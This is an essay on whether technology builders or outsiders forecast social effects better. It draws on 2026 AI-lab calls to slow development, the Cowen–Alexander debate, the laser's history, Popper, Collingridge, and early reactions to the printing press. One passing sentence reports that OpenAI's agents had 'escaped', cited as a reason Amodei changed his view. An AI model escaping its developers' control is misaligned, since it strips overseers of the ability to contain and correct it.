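When people correctly predict their own conduct, they show control more than insight. A person who says she will have soup for dinner needs little insight to be right, because she decides what to eat, though her guests may find the forecast useful. Similarly, it makes sense to ask the head of a lab when its next model will appear, because he can delay it. Anthropic, for example, recently put back its release schedule and postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

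But a sincere plan can still fail if it needs other people's cooperation. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that it asks the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI endorsed the effort, saying it believed that AI development may at some point accelerate so much "that the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement" (reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had a social effect in mind when he said on a podcast that society may need time to "harden" around new capabilities.

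This forecast about society comes with a plan for changing society, and the plan depends on governments and rivals. A lab that slows down alone may fall behind. Even if a slowdown needs only five willing firms to keep a promise, and each is independently 90% likely to keep it, the chance that all five will is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

Washington has not followed the plan so far. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings "slamming into political intransigence" in September. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House that month, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI leaders were themselves becoming a political liability. An expert on Congress would probably have predicted this response better than an expert on neural networks.

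Builders also revise their plans. In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" and saw a path only to slight moderation. By September he was writing that the industry must slow down, though he still opposed a halt. He said he had changed his position because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had escaped. His January claim, which looked like a forecast about politics, was partly a statement of what he was then prepared to attempt.

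Forecasts that serve as warnings are also hard to judge for accuracy. Amodei says that he talks about job losses so that governments and firms can prepare for them. If his warning leads them to prepare, and their preparations keep the losses small, his forecast will look wrong.

### What builders gain from their predictions

A builder who predicts that a technology will transform the world is also describing an attractive investment. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public, with talk of a $30 trillion market. Amodei himself had written in 2024 that it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", or promoting whatever you have money in, and gave this as one reason for talking more about AI's risks than its benefits.

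David Sacks, who co-chairs the American president's council on science and technology, thinks that talk of risk can be self-interested too. In a reply quoted by VandeHei and Allen, he called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", in which an industry obtains rules that serve its own interests. He argues that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If audits and risk assessments cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would owe twice its revenue. Sacks adds that a big lab can spread the cost over a single family of models, whereas businesses use many small custom ones.

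The charge is plausible but incomplete. The testing rules Amodei proposed earlier in 2026 would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power, which would spare many start-ups, and they would let the government block Anthropic's own releases. Safety advocates also have a reason to regulate small models that is unrelated to market share, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Sacks made his career investing in start-ups, so his forecast of regulation's effects deserves the same scrutiny as Amodei's.

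In September, David Sacks made the simpler point that the labs do not need Washington's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* for the conservative site Townhall. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that he is right about small steps. For larger steps, the labs can reasonably answer that they fear being overtaken, but a company with no intention of slowing down would say the same thing.

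If hopeful predictions attract investors and frightening ones attract favourable rules or a good reputation, self-interest can explain almost anything a builder might say, so we can't use it to decide which predictions to disbelieve. Quartz raised this kind of suspicion about Amodei's January essay, which it said read partly as a "positioning statement" that presented Anthropic as the one lab worrying out loud.

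It explains less well why some people have warned at their own expense. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the following year and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let him keep them.) A 2024 open letter, covered in The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*, accused AI companies of retaliating against people who raised safety concerns. "Pacing the Frontier" is weaker evidence, because senior executives signed it and employees who joined them risked little.

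A warning that requires personal sacrifice is good evidence that the speaker is sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Resignations also give a lopsided picture of opinion inside a lab, since employees who see no danger have no reason to leave over it.

Vested interests can affect a forecast without anyone lying. People who think AI will have little impact seldom apply to work at an AI lab, so a lab's staff can be honest but unrepresentative. An executive whose honest estimate is one to five years may find it convenient to emphasize the one-year figure. These influences change how much a listener should revise their own view after hearing a forecast, but they don't make the forecast false.

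Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a new system is dangerous. A disinterested engineer would warn her 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were not. After a warning, the probability of danger should be

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 79%.

Now suppose that the engineer's firm benefits from alarm, so he would also warn her about a safe system 60% of the time. His warning then raises her estimate from 30% to only 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or about 39%. But she would be wrong to lower her estimate below 30% because he had something to gain. That would make sense only if he were more likely to warn about safe systems than about dangerous ones.

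A forecaster's motives matter less when outsiders can check the evidence. Cryptographers could examine the attack on the encryption standards without forming an opinion of Anthropic's motives. Nobody can yet check a prediction about the labour market of 2030, so listeners have to judge it more by the forecaster's incentives and past record.

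## The view that nobody can foresee the effects

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that no one is good at predicting a technology's effects even in the medium term, whereas critics and defenders of builders both assume that somebody is well placed to forecast them. He made this argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He wrote that no one at the beginning of printing had "any real idea" of the changes it would bring, and that people at the start of the fossil fuel era did little better. He thinks we can predict short-term effects, but imperfectly. The people he lists as unable to predict further ahead include "your next door neighbor"; Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to kill everyone; and Sam Altman, who builds AI.

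If Cowen is right, Gutenberg's mechanic and the polymath were equally unable to foresee printing's effects, and it makes no sense to ask which of them to consult. But he quotes nobody from either period, so his claim about printing still needs checking against what people wrote at the time.

Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", which means treating every specific scenario as unlikely. He also warns that long arguments about the future tend to make people gloomier. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so it takes far less detail to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a changed society could hold together. This warning is sensible for both builders and outsiders.

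He then concludes that "we should take the plunge" and develop AI. He expects readers to ask whether they should board a plane with no idea whether it can land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option, because the long calm most Americans have lived through is ending anyway. He adds that the alternative to American AI may be Chinese AI. He still supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it.

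Cowen also makes forecasts in the same post. He expects AI's good effects to outweigh the bad considerably, which conflicts with his claim that nobody can foresee the future. He could reply that earlier inventions mostly turned out well, but using that base rate assumes that the past is evidence about the future.

### Whether ignorance is reassuring

Scott Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. He described this fallacy as arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He thought people had made the same mistake for years about when advanced AI would arrive. They said nobody could know the date, acted as if this meant "not soon", and were then surprised by GPT-4.

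Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody could predict what would happen next, but people would still worry. He then tries three ways to justify Cowen's calm on the basis of Cowen's uncertainty.

One approach is to use a base rate. Humanity has produced perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed everyone, so the risk from the next one looks tiny. Alexander answers that about a dozen times in human evolution, a more intelligent species has replaced its ancestors, which died out each time, and this suggests a risk near 100%. The second comparison is weak because nobody knows how much the successors contributed to each extinction. But Alexander's example still shows that choosing one comparison over the other requires an argument, which Cowen did not give.

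Another approach is to count possibilities, of which human extinction is only one. But the answer depends on how we divide them up. If the starship either kills us or does not, and we treat these as equally likely, the risk is 50%. If we split "does not" into 99 possibilities, such as trading with us, preaching to us and settling on Venus, and treat all 100 as equally likely, the risk falls to 1%, even though we have learned nothing new about the ship.

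The last is to treat anything unproven as impossible. Alexander compares this with early statements that there was "no evidence" of the new coronavirus spreading between people, made before anyone had studied the question.

Alexander's own rule has a similar problem. He says that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But "the aliens will kill us", "the aliens will buy some uranium and leave" and "the ship is an empty husk" cannot all have a probability of 50%, because at most one is true and the total would be 150%. We therefore can't get a probability from total uncertainty alone. Alexander's estimate at the time, a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction, has to rest on specific arguments about AI, as he accepts.

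Alexander is a little unfair to Cowen, whose case for going ahead also rested on the end of a long period of calm and on competition with China. Those are reasons to accept a risk, but they do not make it small. Alexander is right about that, but he has not shown that anyone can forecast AI's effects. Cowen could be right that nobody can foresee them and still have no grounds for calling extinction a "distant possibility".

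### Why uses are hard to foresee

Economic history offers better evidence for Cowen's premise. In his 1996 conference paper *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, Rosenberg set aside the many inventions that fail and asked why people so often misjudge the ones that succeed, even after seeing them work. One of his main examples is the laser, which produces an intense, narrow beam of light of a single wavelength. Charles Townes and Arthur Schawlow published the theory in 1958, and Theodore Maiman built the first working laser in 1960.

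Schawlow worked at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, and Townes was a consultant there. By Townes's account, Bell's patent department at first refused to patent their idea for the laser because light waves "had never been of any importance to communications". In 1966 the best transatlantic telephone cable could carry 138 conversations at once. The first transatlantic cable to use laser light, laid in 1988, could carry 40,000, and cables of the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million.

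Rosenberg thinks such mistakes have several causes, the first being that most inventions are crude when they first appear. Maiman's laser gave only brief flashes, but a telephone line needs a steady beam. Forecasting what an invention will do requires forecasting years of improvements to it, which is what most research and development money pays for. Experts can get even the next improvement wrong. In 1940 a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences judged that a gas turbine for aircraft would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, far too much to be practical. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

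Even a polished invention may have properties that nobody knows how to use. People could start by thinking of the car as a replacement for the horse and carriage, but the laser was not an obvious substitute for anything. Medicines, too, often turn out to have uses their makers did not expect. Doctors first used beta-blockers for two heart conditions and by the 1990s were prescribing them for more than 20 conditions, including alcoholism.

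The patent lawyers' main difficulty was that the laser was of little use to a telephone company without optical fibre, a thin strand of glass that guides light. Doctors were already using optical fibre to look inside the body in the early 1960s, but it was not yet good enough to carry telephone calls. Rosenberg points out that even in 1981, an excellent book on the telecommunications industry did not discuss fibre optics.

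People also tend to fit a new invention into the system they already have. In the 1830s many thought of railways as feeders for the canals, to be built where the ground was too difficult for a canal, and Rosenberg finds the same habit in Bell's view of the telephone and Marconi's of radio. Similarly, *Laser Evolution* (Hecht 2009) describes how Bell Labs engineers tried to send laser light down hollow pipes with heaters along them, because they had already developed hollow pipes for very short radio waves. The pipes never became a practical telephone system.

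Many inventions begin as answers to a narrow problem and then spread to industries their inventors know nothing about. British engineers built steam engines to pump water out of mines, and for a long time people regarded the engine as a pump. It later drove textile mills, ships, trains and electrical generators. Computers also spread to uses that their early designers were not working towards. By the 1990s airlines were using them, together with weather satellites, to save fuel by finding flight paths that took account of high-altitude winds. Rosenberg thought this probably saved the airlines over $1 billion a year.

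An invention also has to meet a need at a price somebody will pay. Concorde flew superbly but lost British and French taxpayers billions of dollars. The Walkman, by contrast, combined existing batteries, tape and earphones, and it succeeded because Akio Morita of Sony saw that people would want music while they walked.

Finally, competing technologies improve too. Between 1850 and 1880, after steamships had begun to threaten wooden sailing ships, shipbuilders made some of their greatest improvements to the sailing ships and cut the crews needed by two-thirds. An invention can also lose to something newer. Communications satellites had excellent prospects until optical fibre took much of their business in the 1980s.

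Rosenberg adds that we know very little about how these causes affect one another. The earlier calculation, with four steps at 80% each, depends on a forecaster being able to put a sensible number on each step. He thinks nobody could have done that for the laser or the computer, and that "ignorance" is a better word than "uncertainty".

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, replying at the same conference, pointed out that Rosenberg had left out resistance to new technology. Barthélemy Thimonnier, a French inventor of the sewing machine, had to flee after opponents burned down his workshop. Whether a community will accept a machine is a political question, and it may be hard to answer from the machine's design.

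### What the laser's builders expected

The laser's inventors saw its connection with communications, although the story of the patent department suggests that nobody did. According to Laser Focus World's *Scientist's life traces laser's history*, the doubts came from one young patent lawyer, whom Bell overruled. EE World's *Today in engineering history the laser is patented* gives the title of Bell's 1960 patent as "masers and maser communication system". (A maser is the laser's microwave predecessor.)

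Maiman predicted his invention's uses better still. When he announced his laser on 7 July 1960, he named five: amplifying light, studying matter, communicating in space, adding communication channels, and concentrating light for chemistry, industry and medicine. Hecht calls the list prophetic, and it was more useful than the newspaper stories about death rays.

Maiman forecast the use correctly, but nobody that year foresaw how it would become practical. The early plan was to send beams through the open air, and within months a Bell team had fired laser pulses between two towers 25 miles apart. Open air worked poorly for telephone calls, and the pipes failed too. The breakthrough came in 1970, when researchers in Leningrad and at Bell Labs made small semiconductor lasers that shone continuously at room temperature, and the Corning glass company made the first fibre clear enough to be promising.

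His list deserves only moderate credit, because it had no dates and "chemistry, industry and medicine" is broad enough to be easily proved right. It also covered only uses, not their social effects. Nothing on it suggested that cheap long-distance communication would later let American and British companies move their call centres to India and the Philippines.

In the Academy of Achievement interview *Charles H. Townes, Ph.D*, Townes said that when he conceived the maser he immediately thought of communications and radar, which he had worked on, and of scientific research, which he cared about most. He did not think of surgery. One of the first medical uses of the laser was to reattach detached retinas, and Townes said he could not have predicted it because he "had never heard of a detached retina". Eye surgeons knew about the condition but not about lasers. Forecasting this use required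 both kinds of knowledge, so a builder and a surgeon might have done it best together.

Rosenberg admits that his evidence is "anecdotal", though he says he deliberately included many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century. The economist Luc Soete, who also replied to him, suspected that this didn't solve the problem. Historians may take an interest in a technology because its effects surprised people, in which case a collection of famous technologies will overstate how common such surprises are. Soete also thought uncertainty varies between fields. Drug research involves a lot of trial and error, whereas chip designers were following a fairly predictable path towards smaller components. The chip example suggests that builders are well placed to forecast mainly their technology's capabilities, since a designer could know how small the next chip would be without knowing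 what people would do with it.

Rosenberg's cases show that intelligent people often fail to see what a working invention is for, but not that everyone fails equally. Morita saw a market that others had missed, and Maiman saw more than Bell's lawyer did, so Rosenberg's examples fit badly with Cowen's "no one".

### Popper's argument from future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper offered a reason for this view that does not depend on collecting cases. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws from which we can predict its course.

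1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of historical development on which to base predictions.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

Few people would deny the first step, so the argument depends almost entirely on the second. Popper defended it in his preface, excerpted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". A person who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. He accepted that this was not a logical proof, but said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific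 methods.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought that science mostly produces conditional predictions. In his view, long-range unconditional predictions are possible only for systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive. The solar system is close enough to this for astronomers to predict eclipses, but a society is not. Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A trend can stop when the conditions behind it change, so a builder who extends a line on a graph is relying on those conditions to last.

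The argument is weaker against ordinary forecasts than it first appears. Popper himself said that it doesn't rule out conditional predictions about society, and that it rules out historical predictions only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome. Many social effects don't depend on new knowledge. For example, once cheap cars existed, the roads could fill with traffic without any further discovery.

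Forecasters can also predict that people will learn something without knowing what they will learn. In 1966 Charles Kao and George Hockham, engineers at a British telecommunications laboratory, calculated that optical fibre could carry telephone traffic if it lost no more than 20 decibels of light per kilometre, which leaves 1% of the light after one kilometre. Existing fibre lost far more, but they argued that impurities caused most of the loss and that no law of physics prevented a purer glass. They did not know how to make that glass, which Corning produced four years later. Their forecast was less than a historicist would want, but it would have been very useful to a telephone company planning its next cable.

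Popper's second step applies to everyone, so it gives no general reason to prefer a historian's forecast to an engineer's. It may even slightly favor builders, since they know about discoveries they have not yet announced.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, was interested in how ignorance affects people who have to make decisions. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his 1980 statement of the problem. Society can easily change a technology while it is young, but does not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are obvious, "control has become costly and slow". For example, a city could have planned around the car fairly cheaply in 1900, but had little reason to. By the time the need was clear in 1960, its residents had bought houses that they could reach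 only by road.

Collingridge's dilemma is a generalisation about how technologies usually develop, and it has exceptions. Scientists warned about the atomic bomb before anyone had used one. Some harms are also easy to correct after they appear, as when a company can repair a software fault overnight. Collingridge said that too little is known early on to justify control, not that nothing is known. Whether the evidence is sufficient depends partly on how much a government demands before it acts.

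He therefore advised governments to depend less on forecasts, to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, and to keep several options open. Suppose a town can build one large waste incinerator for $200 million or ten small ones for $25 million each, which is $250 million altogether. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that recycling will make most of the capacity unnecessary, and that the town will find out in time to stop after building two small ones. The expected cost of the small incinerators is then 0.7 × $250 million + 0.3 × $50 million, or $190 million, which is less than the cost of the large one.

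The same example shows that flexibility doesn't remove the need for forecasts, because someone still has to estimate how likely a mistake is. If the chance is only 10%, the small incinerators have an expected cost of $230 million, and the town should build the large one.

Collingridge distrusted the scientific experts who usually make such forecasts. He thought they tended to be too optimistic and too technical, and to serve the large organisations that commissioned their work. Genus and Stirling mention Robert Kehoe, a dominant expert on lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a wrong limit for safe exposure. Kehoe was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive for petrol. Because he was both a specialist and an employee of the builder, his case is a reason for caution about trusting either group.

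Collingridge also noticed that forecasts can bring about what they predict. Energy planners who expect demand to grow build extra power stations just in case. Consumers use more because supply is plentiful, and the forecast comes true. Similarly, a laboratory head who correctly predicts the date of his laboratory's next release has influence over that date.

Cowen, Rosenberg and Collingridge all start from deep uncertainty, but they give different advice. Cowen wants to go ahead despite it. Rosenberg wants governments to spread their research money over many alternatives and avoid early commitments to huge projects. Collingridge wants decisions that people can reverse. Deep uncertainty alone therefore isn't enough to decide what to do about a new technology. The choice also depends on what would be lost by waiting and whether a mistake could be undone, which both depend partly on the future.

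### Where the three views part

The deepest disagreement is about whether some groups forecast social effects better than others. Critics of builders expect domain experts to do better, and defenders expect builders to have at least an early advantage. Cowen expects no group to forecast well beyond the short term. There would be serious doubt about his view if one group had repeatedly beaten the others on the same questions over periods of a decade or more, but a single success such as Maiman's is not enough.

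The three views also differ on whether people who control a technology control its uses. Amodei believes they largely do. That is easier to accept for a company that runs its system on its own computers and can refuse a customer than for Maiman, who published a description of his laser and could not decide how surgeons or armies used their own lasers. Builders without such control have to predict how strangers will behave, just as everyone else does.

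Some effects may be predictable from the machine itself. A physicist who knows how the eye focuses light can predict that a strong laser beam will damage a retina, without knowing anything about society. She could not have predicted from physics that lasers would help to move call centres to Manila. Critics of builders can accept the first kind of forecast and still reject the second. Cowen's distinction between the short term and everything later does not capture this difference, because a forecast about the distant future can still depend on very little except the machine.

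## What contemporaries expected of the printing press

Tyler Cowen claims that no one at the beginning of printing had "any real idea" of the changes ahead. We can check this against what people wrote at the time. Johann Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450, and Martin Luther's attack on indulgences set off the Reformation in 1517. Anyone who described printing's effect on the Church before 1517 was making a forecast, but by 1550 such a writer was mostly describing what had already happened.

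### The first printers

Gutenberg left no letter or diary explaining what he thought his invention would do, so we have to infer his expectations from what he printed. His surviving early work includes Latin grammars for schools, a calendar for 1455 that urged German rulers to fight the Turks, and indulgences, which were certificates that reduced the punishment for a donor's sins. The printed indulgences had a blank space for the donor's name. Gutenberg also printed about 180 copies of a large Latin Bible, using 1,600 gulden borrowed from Johann Fust, a Mainz businessman.

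These products suggest that Gutenberg and Fust expected the Church to be their main customer. They were right about the Bible. Enea Silvio Piccolomini, later Pope Pius II, saw some of its pages in Frankfurt and wrote in March 1455 that every copy had a buyer. The calendar shows that people in Mainz already saw the press as a way to spread a political appeal in German, although the idea may have come from whoever paid for the calendar rather than from its printers.

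Later printers were often worse at judging their market. Conrad Sweynheym and Arnold Pannartz, who brought printing to Italy, told the pope in 1472 that their house was full of unsold sheets but had no food. The historian Alexander Lee writes in *The war against printing* (Engelsberg Ideas) that about 100 printing houses operated in Venice up to 1490, but only 23 of them were active in the following decade.

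Early printers who wrote about their invention mostly described the method and thanked God for it. In the closing note of a Latin dictionary printed in Mainz in 1460, the writer, who may have been Gutenberg, says that God often reveals to the humble what he hides from the learned. William Caxton, a merchant who became England's first printer, came a little closer to a social forecast. Around 1473 he explained that he had printed a book so that "every man" could have a copy at once.

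Aldus Manutius of Venice predicted how people would use his pocket-sized classics. According to Primary Sources on Copyright, an online collection of documents, in 1501 he recommended them to a politician for his free time and to an army captain for the battlefield. The books sold very well, and a scholar wrote in 1516 that even people too ignorant to understand them were buying them eagerly. But Caxton and Aldus were predicting who would read their books and when, which is narrower than predicting how readers would change politics or religion.

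### Churchmen who wanted uniform worship

Many churchmen wanted to use printing to make their service books uniform. Scribes made mistakes and local customs differed, so the prayers in one church might not match those in the next. In 1457 Nicholas of Cusa, a cardinal and philosopher, had his diocese forbid any changes to the text of its service books, on pain of excommunication. Kawohl, in *Commentary on Privilege of the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg*, considers him one of the first people to see that printing could protect such texts. The evidence for this is second-hand and comes partly from Giovanni Andrea Bussi, Cusa's former secretary, who said that Cusa had wanted to bring the "holy art" of printing to Rome. Bussi was editing books for the printers Sweynheym and Pannartz when he wrote this, so he had a reason to give their business a famous patron.

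We know more about Rudolf of Scherenberg, the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg, because he spent money on the idea. In 1477 he commissioned a printed guide for priests to use in correcting their own manuscripts. It seems to have failed, since 250 copies were still in stock six years later. In 1479 he had three printers produce an approved breviary, the book of daily prayers, for the whole diocese. Kawohl argues that Rudolf cared more about uniformity than saving money, because checking the printed copies took so much work.

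Rudolf's plan worked in Würzburg, where printers produced six more editions of the breviary in the next 22 years. The Catholic Church as a whole standardised the Mass only after the Council of Trent ended in 1563. By then Protestants were printing their own service books. The churchmen had been right that printing could make worship uniform, but had not considered that rival churches could use it in the same way.

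Even the people who wanted identical copies did not fully understand how a press made them. After the diocese of Regensburg printed a mass book in 1485, its clergy proofread the copies one by one and thanked God for the "divine miracle" that they all matched. Two years later, clergy in Freising checked a breviary the same way. Checking each copy made some sense, because printers sometimes corrected an error partway through a print run, but it also shows how new the idea of an edition was.

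### Scholars, scribes and a bookseller

*Divine Art, Infernal Machine* (2011), by the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, examines how people received printing. She concludes that in Europe "positive responses far outweighed negative ones", and that the stories of hostile monks, crowds shouting about witchcraft and scribes losing their livelihoods "seem to be baseless" (passages collected in Whiki's *Eisenstein 2011*).

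Bussi, one of the enthusiasts, wrote that even the poorest could now build a library. He was advertising as well as forecasting, but he was right that books were getting cheaper. Printed books in Italy cost about half as much as manuscripts by around 1470, according to Kawohl, although that was still too much for the very poor.

Niccolò Perotti, an archbishop and Latin scholar, thought the printing press a great gift to mankind until he read Bussi's 1470 edition of Pliny, the Roman writer on natural history, according to History of Information's *Niccolò Perotti Makes the First Call for Press Censorship*. He then realised that people of little learning could publish whatever they liked in hundreds of copies. He proposed that the pope appoint a scholar to check texts before anyone in Rome printed them, and had himself in mind for the post, but nothing came of the plan.

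Perotti was right about the danger. *The First Call for Press Censorship* (Monfasani, 1988) quotes a modern scholar's view that Erasmus's faulty Greek New Testament of 1516 set a standard that resisted correction for 400 years. A rival claimed that Perotti himself had corrupted the text of Pliny in 275 places in his 1473 edition, and that 400 copies proved it. But Perotti had missed, as this quarrel shows, that when hundreds of scholars own the same text, they can find its errors and tell each other about them.

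Scribes worried about more immediate effects. In May 1472, copyists in Genoa petitioned against the low prices of printed books, but the authorities rejected the petition. Wolfgang Schmitz describes this case in the journal TECA (2021), along with that of Antonio Sinibaldi, a Florentine scribe who complained in 1480 that he had less work. Sinibaldi was asking for a tax reduction and probably exaggerated. Still, calling the stories about scribes "baseless" seems too strong, at least for these two cities.

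In 1473 or 1474, Filippo de Strata, a friar and scribe on the Venetian island of Murano, asked the Doge, Venice's head of state, to suppress the presses. History of Information's *Scribe Filippo de Strata's Polemic Against Printing* reproduces his appeal in English. He complained that printers were driving scribes out of their homes and corrupting the young with cheap Roman love poetry. He also mocked the idea that men could "turn themselves into doctors in three years" by buying a few books.

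Schmitz quotes the scholar Thomas Haye's summary of a fear Filippo expressed across his writings. Filippo thought that cheap books would let people study theology without a teacher. They would compare the authorities, notice that they contradicted each other, and lose respect for both scholarship and the Church. Every cook and stable boy would set himself up as a teacher. His prediction fits some religious arguments of the 1520s, about half a century later, fairly well.

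Filippo deserves some credit for this but was not a reliable forecaster. He also told the Doge that Venice had never had so few books or so few people who wanted them, but printers there had already produced 176 editions, and by 1500 they had produced more than 4,000. An early sixteenth-century writer said that sellers thrust books at passers-by "like cats in a bag", according to the New York Academy of Medicine's *The Culture of Venetian Print*. Filippo made so many complaints that some were likely to prove right, and he had an obvious interest in stopping the presses.

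Vespasiano da Bisticci, a Florentine manuscript seller, often appears beside Filippo as an enemy of printing. He famously said that a printed book would have been "ashamed" in the library of Federico da Montefeltro, the Duke of Urbino. This was a judgement of taste, and it was inaccurate about the library. Critelli, in *Non v'è ignuno a stampa?*, shows that the duke owned printed books and that his scribes copied some of their manuscripts from printed editions. Vespasiano's business decisions are better evidence of what he expected. Le Poidevin (2022), in *Vespasiano Da Bisticci*, says that by the time Vespasiano closed his shop in 1480, he could no longer compete with the press.

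Johannes Trithemius, abbot of Sponheim in Germany, made the forecast that is easiest to check. In his 1492 praise of scribes, quoted by History of Information, he said that writing on parchment would last a thousand years but that a paper book could last 200 at most. He was wrong about paper, since paper copies of Gutenberg's Bible are still legible after more than 550 years. He also confused the material with the method, since both scribes and printers used paper as well as animal skin, as Needham points out in *Book Production on Paper and Vellum in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries*.

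Trithemius supported printing. According to Purple Motes, he called the invention "marvelous" and expanded his monastery's library from 40 books to 2,000, including many printed ones. He had a Mainz printer publish his praise of scribes. Brann (1979), in *A Monastic Dilemma Posed by the Invention of Printing*, calls him one of the press's most vigorous advocates. He wanted monks to keep copying books by hand partly because he thought no other manual work suited them so well.

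The Florentine scholar Bartolomeo della Fonte thought printing would protect ancient texts because more copies would exist. His argument was better than Trithemius's, which compared single books, because the number of copies mattered more than the durability of each. Suppose one parchment manuscript has a 10% chance of lasting 500 years and one paper copy has only a 1% chance. If the copies survive independently, an edition of 180 has an 84% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰) of leaving at least one.

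### Censorship as a forecast

Early censorship can show what the authorities expected of printing, since rulers usually ban things they think will do harm. But some of it was only a response to trouble that had already occurred. In 1478 the city government of Cologne sued to stop a printed book that challenged its authority, and the next year Pope Sixtus IV gave the city's university power to police the trade.

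Berthold of Henneberg, the Archbishop of Mainz, looked further ahead in his edict of 22 March 1485. He praised printing as a "divine art" and was proud that it came from his city, but he complained that vain or greedy men were using it to publish German translations of religious books. He thought German too poor a language to express the books' ideas, and asked how "ignorant and unlearned men and women" could identify the true meaning of scripture. He banned the printing or sale of any German translation that scholars at Mainz or Erfurt had not approved, and threatened offenders with excommunication, fines and the loss of their books.

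He was partly complaining about translations already on sale, but his fear about their readers was a forecast, and events largely confirmed it. Printers went on producing German Bibles, and in 1522 Luther published his own translation of the New Testament. Three years later, rebellious peasants cited the Bible to support their demands. Luther, who had done the most to give ordinary Germans the text, told them that they had misread it.

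Berthold could expect this without unusual insight into printing. Followers of the Bohemian preacher Jan Hus had fought the Church and the Empire in the 1420s, before Gutenberg printed anything. In 1476 a shepherd named Hans Böhm preached near Würzburg against taxes and the clergy, supposedly to crowds of up to 40,000, until Rudolf's government burned him at the stake. A German bishop therefore knew that popular religious revolts happened from time to time, and could reasonably expect cheap books in German to make them more likely.

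But we can't infer from a ban how likely its author thought the harm was. If a new heresy would cost the Church 1,000 gulden and approving books would cost 10, approval is worthwhile as long as it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the heresy. People likewise insure their houses without expecting a fire.

The popes extended the system of approval. Innocent VIII made it compulsory in a 1487 bull (a formal papal decree), which Free Speech History's *1486-7* describes. Alexander VI issued a similar bull for parts of Germany in 1501, calling the press very useful for spreading approved books and very harmful if it spread bad ones. In May 1515, two and a half years before Luther began his protest, Leo X applied the rule to the whole Church. He welcomed cheap books, but complained that printers were selling works that attacked the faith and people of high rank, and said there was daily fear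 of worse scandals.

Leo's timing was excellent, but his warning was vague. He did not say what the scandals would be or where they would happen, and he was partly extending a trend he had already noticed. Still, his bull is a reason to qualify Tufekci's claim that the Church expected printing simply to give it more Bibles and indulgences. Many churchmen did expect this, but Berthold and three popes also saw a danger.

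In his review of *Divine Art, Infernal Machine*, Frost associates the darker view with the sixteenth century, when people realised that anyone could print an attack on the Church. The Mainz edict shows that some had begun to worry earlier. Because the bans failed, we can test the fears behind them more fairly than a warning that people heed, which may prevent the outcome it predicts.

### Statements made after 1517

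Luther did not foresee how widely printers would spread his work. In 1518 he told Pope Leo X that he could not understand how his theses against indulgences had spread so far, because he had written them for scholars at his own university. He later called printing God's last and greatest gift, by which God was spreading the true religion, but by then he had already seen this happen.

He also predicted that printing would be the last flame before the end of the world. Many early Protestants agreed and, in Eisenstein's account, celebrated the invention as a sign that the Antichrist would soon fall and the last days were near. They had direct experience of the press's power but still drew the wrong conclusion about the future, because they fitted the press into a story they already believed.

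John Foxe, who wrote the English *Book of Martyrs*, had worked for four years as a proofreader for Johannes Oporinus, a printer in Basel. By 1570 he was writing that the pope would have to abolish printing or printing would eventually root him out. Protestants had already taken power in England, Scotland and much of Germany, and Foxe expected that trend to continue. But the papacy survived, partly because Catholics used printing too.

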